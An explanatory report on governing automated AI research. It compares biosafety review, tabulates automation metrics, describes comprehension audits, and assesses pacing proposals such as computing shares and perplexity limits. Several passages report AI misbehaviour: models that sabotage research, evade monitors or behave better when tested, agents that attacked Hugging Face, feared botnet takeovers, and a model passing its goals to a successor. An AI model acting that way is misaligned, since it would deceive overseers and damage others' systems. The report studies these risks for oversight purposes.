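### What the record shows about compliance and missed cases

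Nobody can count how many pandemics review has prevented. No known pandemic has come from a project that passed the 2017 review, but with so few projects, that would probably be true even if the review were useless.

As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the short pauses of 1974 and 2012, but they have followed detailed rules less reliably. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach became public only afterwards. It was probably not dangerous, but it happened during a race with other laboratories, and AI companies face the same temptation to break rules.

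The best-known dispute over a missed case involves EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016, NIH staff decided that the funding pause didn't cover the proposed experiments, but told EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. The health department's inspector general later found that the NIH had waited almost two years before following up on an overdue progress report.

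The viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and the origin of the pandemic remains disputed. The case still shows how much depended on an early decision by the funder's staff that the project needed no special review. After that, their main chance to reconsider came when a report was missing, and they took a long time to use it.

A 2022 experiment at Boston University exposed a different gap in review. Researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early coronavirus strain, and the resulting virus killed eight of ten infected mice. NIH officials said they should have been told about the experiment beforehand. The university answered that it had approved the work itself, that NIH money hadn't directly paid for it, and that the early strain killed all the mice. The new virus was less deadly than the early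 strain but more deadly than Omicron, so it was hard to say whether it had gained a dangerous function.

Scientists still disagree about how good the earlier oversight was. PolitiFact quotes the virologist Felicia Goodrum, who thinks institutions and funders already reviewed experiments carefully and that a lot of gain-of-function research brings great benefit at little risk. Lipsitch doubts some of the benefit, because evolution is partly random and a virus may behave differently outside the laboratory. Reviewers who differ this much about the benefits can reach opposite decisions when they weigh the risks and benefits of the same experiment.

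Overly broad review has drawbacks too. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warns that shutting down whole categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM officer says that funding safer facilities and training would be better than a ban. The tuberculosis suspensions support the complaint about breadth, but they don't show that the new system is too slow, because its 90-day reviews hadn't begun when those projects stopped.

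### Would the same review work for AI?

A US agency can control a biology project largely because it pays for it. Frontier labs pay for most of their research with investors' money and their own revenue, so officials would have no grant to refuse. Some biology research also escapes this kind of control, though on a smaller scale. The U.S. Government makes universities with federal life-science grants report risky work that other funders support, but it can only encourage institutions without such grants to follow its rules. Controlling all private research would need new legislation, and in November 2026 officials were still only planning to explore it, according to Jones Day (2026). Congress would likewise have to give an agency direct power over AI experiments. A threat to withdraw government contracts would probably worry a frontier lab much less than the loss of grants would worry a university.

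Biologists also have a fairly stable list of dangerous experiments. Wain-Hobson observes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy appeared in a 2004 report by the National Academies. Biologists have argued for two decades about how to apply that list. AI researchers have no agreed list of experiments that could speed up AI too much, and anyone who wants to ban kinds of AI research would need to write one.

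A rule that copied the biology wording would cover most ordinary AI research. A rule against work that "seeks" to make a virus more deadly affects little of biology because few biologists try to do that, but most AI researchers try to make models better or cheaper to train. A list would have to name something narrower, such as an agent that chooses its own experiments and trains its successor without anyone approving the steps. Reviewers would still have to decide how much human approval is enough, and a lab could satisfy a badly written rule by having an employee click a button.

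The best time for review also differs. A dangerous virus is a hazard as soon as somebody makes it, so refusing the grant prevents both an accident and a paper. A small trial of a training method is usually harmless and may be the only way to learn whether the method matters, so review before every small trial would be slow and mostly uninformative. Review between a successful small trial and the first large training run would be closer to review at the funding stage in biology, because the lab would know roughly what it had found but wouldn't yet have gained much from it.

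If the lab waits until after the large run to seek review, the reviewer is in the same position as the flu board, or a worse one. Someone who read Fouchier's paper still needed the virus, a secure laboratory and considerable skill to apply what it described, but a lab can use its own training method immediately.

The duty to stop when an experiment gives an unexpected result might transfer to AI better than the list does. An AI team could agree in advance to halt an agent that suddenly completes research far faster than expected, and to tell a reviewer within a day. EcoHealth and the NIH disagreed for years about whether EcoHealth had properly reported its surprising result, which suggests that someone outside the team should check the logs.

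Mirror life is an encouraging precedent only for the parts of AI research that don't exist yet. No lab has publicly shown an AI system that can do all of a lab's research without people, so labs and governments could still set conditions for using such a system before anyone has one. But each step towards automated research gives a lab something it can use the same week, whereas any useful drugs from mirror molecules would come later.

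## Can outsiders see how far AI research is automated?

Review between a small trial and a large training run works only if the reviewer knows what is happening inside the lab at that point, and outsiders know very little. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the 2025 workshop, evidence on automated AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

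A reviewer would want to know how much of the research AI does, whether progress is speeding up as a result, whether safety work is keeping pace, and whether people still understand and control the process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to help answer these questions. Several track what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if staff check as carefully as before, because AI gives them more to check or each decision matters more.

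### Fourteen metrics and their weaknesses

| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects, and answers may leak into training data |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
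| Planted sabotage | How much sabotage the lab's monitoring catches | The AI acts on instructions, so the test doesn't show what it would do unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Whether a model tends to deceive or cheat | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Computing power needed for a given score | How fast efficiency is improving | It doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes |
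| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | People judge their own productivity badly |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Time tracking | A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI | Software can't see thinking, or the quality of the work |
| Faults in AI-made work | Whether human review is keeping up | Reviewers miss faults, and labs may define them differently |
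| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | An AI that evades detection lowers the count |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | People may become more valuable just before full automation |
| Computing power by use | A shift towards running AI agents internally | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and bigger training runs also raise it |
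| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Staff may grant exceptions freely or approve without looking |

Some of these numbers can change even when the level of automation doesn't. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so computing takes 75% of the budget. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, computing's share goes up to 82%, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that AI had replaced people.

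Underestimating how much automation speeds up research is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose AI cuts 90% of the steps in a research project to almost no time. The other 10% take as long as before, so the project can go at most 10 times faster. If AI then takes over half of the remaining steps, the limit rises to 20 times, although the automated share rises by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics barely change. Most of their metrics also measure automation that has already happened.

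The lab would collect most of this data itself, and it might understate automation if it feared regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could run the surveys or check the results. Two of the most useful metrics are AI's role in major decisions and the division of computing power. Chan and colleagues consider both highly sensitive, because competitors could learn a lab's strategy from them. They suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but could hide that one lab was far ahead of the others.

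### Why productivity is hard to measure

Surveys are easy to run, so labs rely on them a lot. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model.

In a larger survey, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For example, someone might use AI to make charts five times as fast, even though most of the charts weren't worth making.

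Controlled trials avoid self-reports, but programmers' growing reluctance to work without AI makes the trials less reliable. METR (2026) had been paying open-source programmers $50 an hour to do tasks of their own choosing, about half of them without AI. More programmers now refuse to take part on those terms, and 30% to 50% of those who do take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trials are therefore likely to underestimate AI's effect, because they miss the people who expect most from it and the tasks where it probably helps most.

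Outsiders can also estimate automation from how much code a company produces. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and his conclusion would be weaker if agents write longer code for the same job. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

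### What labs publish and what they leave out

GovAI's September paper recommends that policymakers consider making labs report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants labs to tell the public more, mostly voluntarily. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

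*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The table compares the two proposals with that list and with the companies' other publications.

| Information | Who asks for it | What OpenAI and Anthropic publish |
|---|---|---|
| How much research AI does | GovAI and IFP | Both publish figures, on different scales |
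| How fast models are improving, and why | GovAI and IFP | Anthropic estimates the speed but withholds much about the causes |
| How spending or computing power divides between research activities | GovAI and IFP | Anthropic publishes some data on resources |
| AI's ability to choose experiments and manage projects | IFP | Some results; most tests cover engineering |
| AI's role in major research decisions | GovAI | Nothing that Bodkin and colleagues list |
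| How people supervise AI agents | GovAI and IFP | Both report how often people intervene |
| The gap between internal and public models | IFP | Nothing that Bodkin and colleagues list |
| How the lab decides to use a model more widely inside | GovAI | Parts of the process, in safety frameworks |
| Incidents with internal AI | GovAI and IFP | Reports on several incidents in 2026 |
| The principles a model should follow | IFP | Both publish them |

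A falling intervention rate is hard to interpret because the agents may have become more reliable or the people may have stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither company has said at what level of these measures it would limit automation.

IFP thinks the labs' commercial objections are manageable because frontier labs in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends. That seems reasonable for broad facts about how models improve. But IFP makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies may not know about, and a lab could claim it for almost anything recent. Outsiders can't tell how much of what Anthropic cut from METR's study would qualify.

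Two bills in Congress would add federal reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much as the state laws do, but the summaries would go to the Commerce Department. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, a lab would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, according to IFP. The word "unprompted" could be a large loophole, because a lab could argue that a model following a researcher's instructions isn't covered, and most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI that assists people.

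### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed outside check so far. It used data on unreleased models, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

Anthropic then removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". But METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though they have to trust METR's reading of it. Publishing everything would have let other researchers argue over the hidden evidence, but it might not have settled the matter, since METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

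Anthropic's August risk report shows what private access adds. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

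In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed, thezvi reports. This was her own reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, and it depends on which earlier period counts as the normal pace.

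People who test only public models may notice a change late. As of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, according to IFP. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae.

METR has done other checks with the labs' cooperation. It lists a March 2026 test of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, which is similar to the planted sabotage test that Chan and colleagues propose, and reviews of two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk. A reviewer that needs a lab's invitation has some reason to avoid offending the lab. METR is funded by donations, which reduces that pressure, and it did publish the finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

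Embedded auditors, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, could follow decisions as staff make them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to accept such evaluators. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish described METR's study as separate from that promise, so the study can't show how well the new arrangement works. GovAI compares embedded auditors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at American nuclear plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. A plant or bank can't send those inspectors away because they work for the government, but a lab may find it easier to withdraw its promise to admit evaluators.

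### Do researchers understand what their AI produced?

Even an auditor with full access might find that nobody at the lab can explain a result. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster.

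Their proposal is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis:

1. Auditors learn the lab's systems, then follow its experiments, code changes and release plans.
2. They pick a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or the conclusions of an experiment. They choose some for their importance or for signs of weak review, and some at random.
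3. They study the code, results and history before they tell the people responsible, and then arrange a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. The contributors explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find a file but not to produce an answer.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the contributors can appeal.

The contributors need a deep understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the process they followed. They also need to know the main findings and the analysis of results well. They need only a limited understanding of why the model behaves as it does internally, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that. At least one contributor must be able to answer for each important part, but no single person has to know everything.

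After a failure, the contributors stop developing that piece of work. The lab must also pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the contributors fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected systems. These restrictions stay in force during an appeal. Individuals face no discipline, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

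If a share f of all work would fail an audit, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. Seventeen audits therefore have a 99% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the work would fail, but only a 58% chance when 5% would. Even 17 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A lab with a few poorly understood but critical projects could easily pass unless the auditors also chose projects by risk.

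Nobody has tested comprehension audits in a frontier lab. For evidence that understanding is slipping, Bodkin and colleagues turned to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026:

- The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the last quarter than in early 2024.
- Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes.
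- People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI use and did not come from bulk accounts.
- For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

Comments per line may have fallen partly because there is more code to review. A reviewer who wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code would leave about 35% as many per line. Reviewers may therefore be paying as much attention in total as they used to, though spreading it over far more code is itself a problem. Comments also fell where there was no trace of AI, perhaps because programmers hid their use of it or because reviewing habits changed for other reasons. A comment is only indirect evidence of understanding, because a good reviewer may read a clear change closely and have nothing to add.

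Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which failing an audit would not restrict development or use. The pilot could show whether auditors agree on grades and whether 90 minutes is enough to expose a rehearsed answer. It would need auditors who are experts in frontier AI and don't depend on the labs for work, and there are few of them. A team could still get full marks in an audit of a method that doubles the pace of research, because the audit tests whether people understand the work, not whether they should go ahead with it.

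### What researchers expect labs to keep private

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities about automated AI research. Seventeen expected the strongest research systems to be used only internally. The interviewees disagreed about red lines (fixed limits that developers must not cross) but broadly supported more transparency. Bodkin and colleagues quote one interviewee who objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold, which suggests that this difficulty is real. Transparency may have had wider support because people who disagree about where a limit belongs can still agree that they need better information.

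Field and his co-authors chose people who knew the subject, so the answers don't represent AI researchers in general. People who work on automating research may take its prospects more seriously than their colleagues, and those employed by labs have a stake in the rules. The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, 17 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share from about half to just over four-fifths.

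## What limits on self-improving AI research have been proposed?

The researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed agreed more readily on transparency than on limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies went further in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping research.

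The employees wanted the option to slow down but didn't specify when or how to use it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) identify three claims behind the request: labs are close to fully automating AI research, automation would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good response. They note that the letter doesn't specifically justify any of these claims and is broad enough to support many different policies. They think there is some evidence for the first claim and couldn't rule out the other two. Lab executives and outside groups have since made more specific proposals.

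### What Amodei asks for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. Amodei thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

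Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Labs would admit embedded outside evaluators, who could check any promise about speed. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei warns that some useful agreements between labs are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

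Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. By his reasoning, the value of a slowdown depends on the safety work labs do during it.

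In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its measures include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

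In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of these principles but doubts they have enough force. A lab could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Labs already test their models, so a duty to test matters only if a bad result has consequences. He also thinks the evaluators now inside labs have received less than the employee-like access they were promised, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

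Anthropic's own commitment is also limited. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's share prospectus states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This may be a routine precaution to keep investors from reading his essay as a business forecast, but nobody can treat the essay as a promise that Anthropic will slow down by any particular amount.

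Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but doubted that research itself would slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, voluntary pacing would widen the gap between internal and public models while labs continued the research that speeds up AI development.

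### Pachocki's limit on how well models predict

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for carrying on quickly was the need for AI systems that can defend against other dangerous AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He accepted that need but refused to let it become "an excuse for recklessness".

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to set a limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls for labs to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Models learn to make these predictions in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Later stages teach them to follow instructions and reason at length.

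Labs usually use the logarithm of perplexity, L, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. With natural logarithms, the geometric mean of those probabilities is e^(−L), so a lower L means better predictions. OpenAI measures L on part of its own code that it kept out of training. The table combines this conversion with the figures in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

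| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

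Pachocki expects more new abilities in the last range, but he doesn't know which ones and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027", and that methods for monitoring models probably won't improve as quickly. He therefore proposes that labs commit not to pass a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. The labs would then set another limit.

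A perplexity limit would close a gap in laws that count computing operations. A model could fall below California's threshold because its training method needs less computation, but it would still be subject to the perplexity limit.

But perplexity doesn't reflect much of the improvement made after pretraining. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. The large improvement between them came mostly from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If labs had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, they could have made almost all of that progress without reaching it. A lab near a limit would also have a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training.

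Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants the limits to use "perplexity and other measurements". According to Mint's *Explained*, he answers that the most surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. That may be true of the abilities in the table, but Mowshowitz is right that everything else about the models was improving at the same time, so the scores can't show that better prediction caused those abilities.

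Labs also train on different data and split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and splitting the text the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other labs could report bits per byte, which divides the prediction error by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens.

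Companies normally try to look good on benchmarks, but a lab close to a limit would want its model to look worse. It might leave code out of the training data, for example, since the test measures how well models predict code, so someone independent would have to choose the test data and the version of the model to test. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small gains near it may bring larger leaps in ability. The same drop in score therefore wouldn't add the same risk at every point on the scale.

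The proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist is still incomplete. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It is also unclear how labs would measure the safety milestone and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

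The figures are valuable even without a limit. OpenAI published them although Pachocki accepted that competitors would see more clearly where the company stands. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish similar figures, but he thinks the legal restrictions that follow its stock market listing may prevent this before 14 December.

OpenAI and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagree about what is speeding up AI progress, which affects what a limit should target. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Amodei thinks AI itself is the main driver, though the cause may differ between the two companies. If OpenAI is right about its own case, a rule against using AI for research would slow it less than a limit on the models themselves.

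### Pausing, or rationing computing power

About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which tentatively suggests four limits the US government could impose.

The simplest proposed limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside labs. The government could require labs to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would stand idle, and an auditor who found a frontier training run would know the lab had broken the rule. Labs could still prepare training data in advance and make existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap, though the American pause on funding for risky virus experiments shows that a temporary measure can last for years.

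Under a longer-lasting version, labs would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, at least 25% for safety research that they publish, and at most 5% to make models more capable. To stop a lab from using its customer business for research, the AI Futures Project would bar it from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from other companies.

The safety share is harder to police, because most research probably helps with both safety and capability. A regulator trying to separate the two would know much less about each experiment than the lab. The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid that judgement by requiring the lab to publish the results of all work done with the safety share, and nearly all of the code. The lab could still use those chips to look for a faster training method, but it would have little reason to, because it would fund the work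 alone and then have to give the method to its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the lab had published the work.

Under this proposal, publication discourages research that speeds up AI development, whereas MIRI and Anthropic withheld work because they feared that publication would encourage it. The two views fit Bostrom's distinction between a single lab choosing to publish and a rule that makes every lab publish. But the incentive depends on the lab wanting to keep its methods secret. A developer like DeepSeek, whose founder thinks a lab loses little by publishing, might willingly use its safety share to look for better training methods.

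The AI Futures Project worries that too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because a lab that had to publish its production code might run its safety experiments on something else. The rule could therefore start with a share of about 5%, small enough that little would go wrong if the lab spent all of it on capabilities. Labs could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors to approve other cuts. The auditors would have to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. The share would rise to 25% once the system seemed to produce mostly safety results.

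To model the effect, the AI Futures Project assumed that the shares begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, which makes the effective research share 10%. In the model, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because it would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research.

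A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as labs buy more chips. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its computing power for capabilities research, a rule cuts that share to 5%, and the lab's total computing power triples every year. The computing power used for this research first falls to a twelfth of its old level, then rises to a quarter after one year and returns to the old level after about two years and three months. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares, which could prevent this if officials acted fast enough.

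### Older or public models only

The AI Futures Project also suggests letting labs use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. People could continue their research, but with older AI systems.

The rule would hold a lab back more as progress sped up. A lab that finishes a new generation of models every nine months would be using tools one generation old. If it finished one every three months, its tools would be three generations old. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that progress under this rule would be faster at low levels of capability, and slower at high ones, than under the computing shares. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate uncontrollably could accept the rule, because it would slow research relatively little if they are right.

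The delay would also postpone when an AI system capable of sabotaging research could work on its successor. The public would probably get to use a model before it began doing AI research, whereas now models often do this research before they are released.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Fixing the billing system clearly wouldn't count, but speeding up software that both the billing system and the training runs depend on might. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference. The group would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit.

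Labs could find other ways around an age limit. The limit would mean little unless the rule treated an old model as new after a few more weeks of training. A lab could also improve the scaffold around an old model, as Weco AI's system did when it rewrote a research agent's code, and the rule would leave this source of self-improvement largely unrestricted.

A simpler version would have no waiting period and let a lab use only publicly released models for AI research. A lab that withheld its newest capabilities, as Musk predicted, could not use them for that research. Release dates are public, so auditors would have less to argue about, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether selling access to a handful of customers counts as a release.

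The danger of this rule is that a lab might release an unsafe model in order to use it for research. When OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it could keep using the base model. Under this rule, it would have lost a research tool as well as a product, so it might have been less willing to shelve the release. A mandatory safety review before release would reduce that danger, and it would also determine whether the model could be used for AI research. Without such a review, the rule could make the public less safe, and it would hardly slow a lab that released every model promptly.

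### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly rather than the speed of AI development, because it thinks speed matters mainly as a cause of risk. Several outside organisations would get employee-level access to each lab and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would average their estimates and require each lab to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

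That figure comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. The project supposes that going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that limits could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three labs each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

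If the labs took longer and used their full allowance each month, the total would keep growing and would reach 60% after 30 months. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on the total as well. Otherwise, labs could spread a very dangerous project over more months and still comply in each one.

The AI Futures Project admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the Project thinks that keeping the risk to even 1% a month might be extremely hard during an intelligence explosion. A lab might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a far more capable model than expected, and assessors would need good reason to believe that managers would follow those plans.

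Under a risk limit, a lab would get credit for some precautions that don't count under a computing limit. It could lower its estimated risk by using a safer but much less efficient algorithm, or by paying for better monitoring. If staff caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, assessors applying a risk limit would expect the lab to withdraw the model, while a computing limit would only slow the lab's work.

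Nobody knows how to measure such a risk. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, but assessors of extinction risk have no comparable record, so it would be hard to tell a good estimate of 1% from a bad one. METR's published review of risks across the labs gives no numerical estimates. The AI Futures Project warns that labs would press assessors for low figures, and that a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. It considers computing limits harder to abuse, since they would apply equally to every lab and a violation would be easier to prove. It also worries that a risk limit would lead labs to concentrate on reducing risk in the next few months and neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

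The four limits therefore need increasing amounts of preparation. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once labs would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The staff disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all support starting with a moderate trial, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

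### Could American labs slow down alone?

Opponents of a domestic limit argue that it would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese labs are 4 to 8 months behind in capabilities but would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. The United States could resume at full speed if China got close.

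A pause could even extend America's lead over China if labs used it to improve security. China might now be able to steal a very capable American model soon after a lab finished it. If so, faster American research would also help China. The AI Futures Project thinks labs could slow their research while rushing to protect what they have.

The AI Futures Project estimates that limits in one country would gain at most about a year. That figure is a judgement, and the plan depends on American officials noticing in time that China had nearly caught up. The earlier evidence about how quickly rivals copy methods gives some support to the idea that Chinese progress would slow. But DeepSeek and other Chinese labs also do original research, and if they need American work less than the project supposes, the limits would gain less time.

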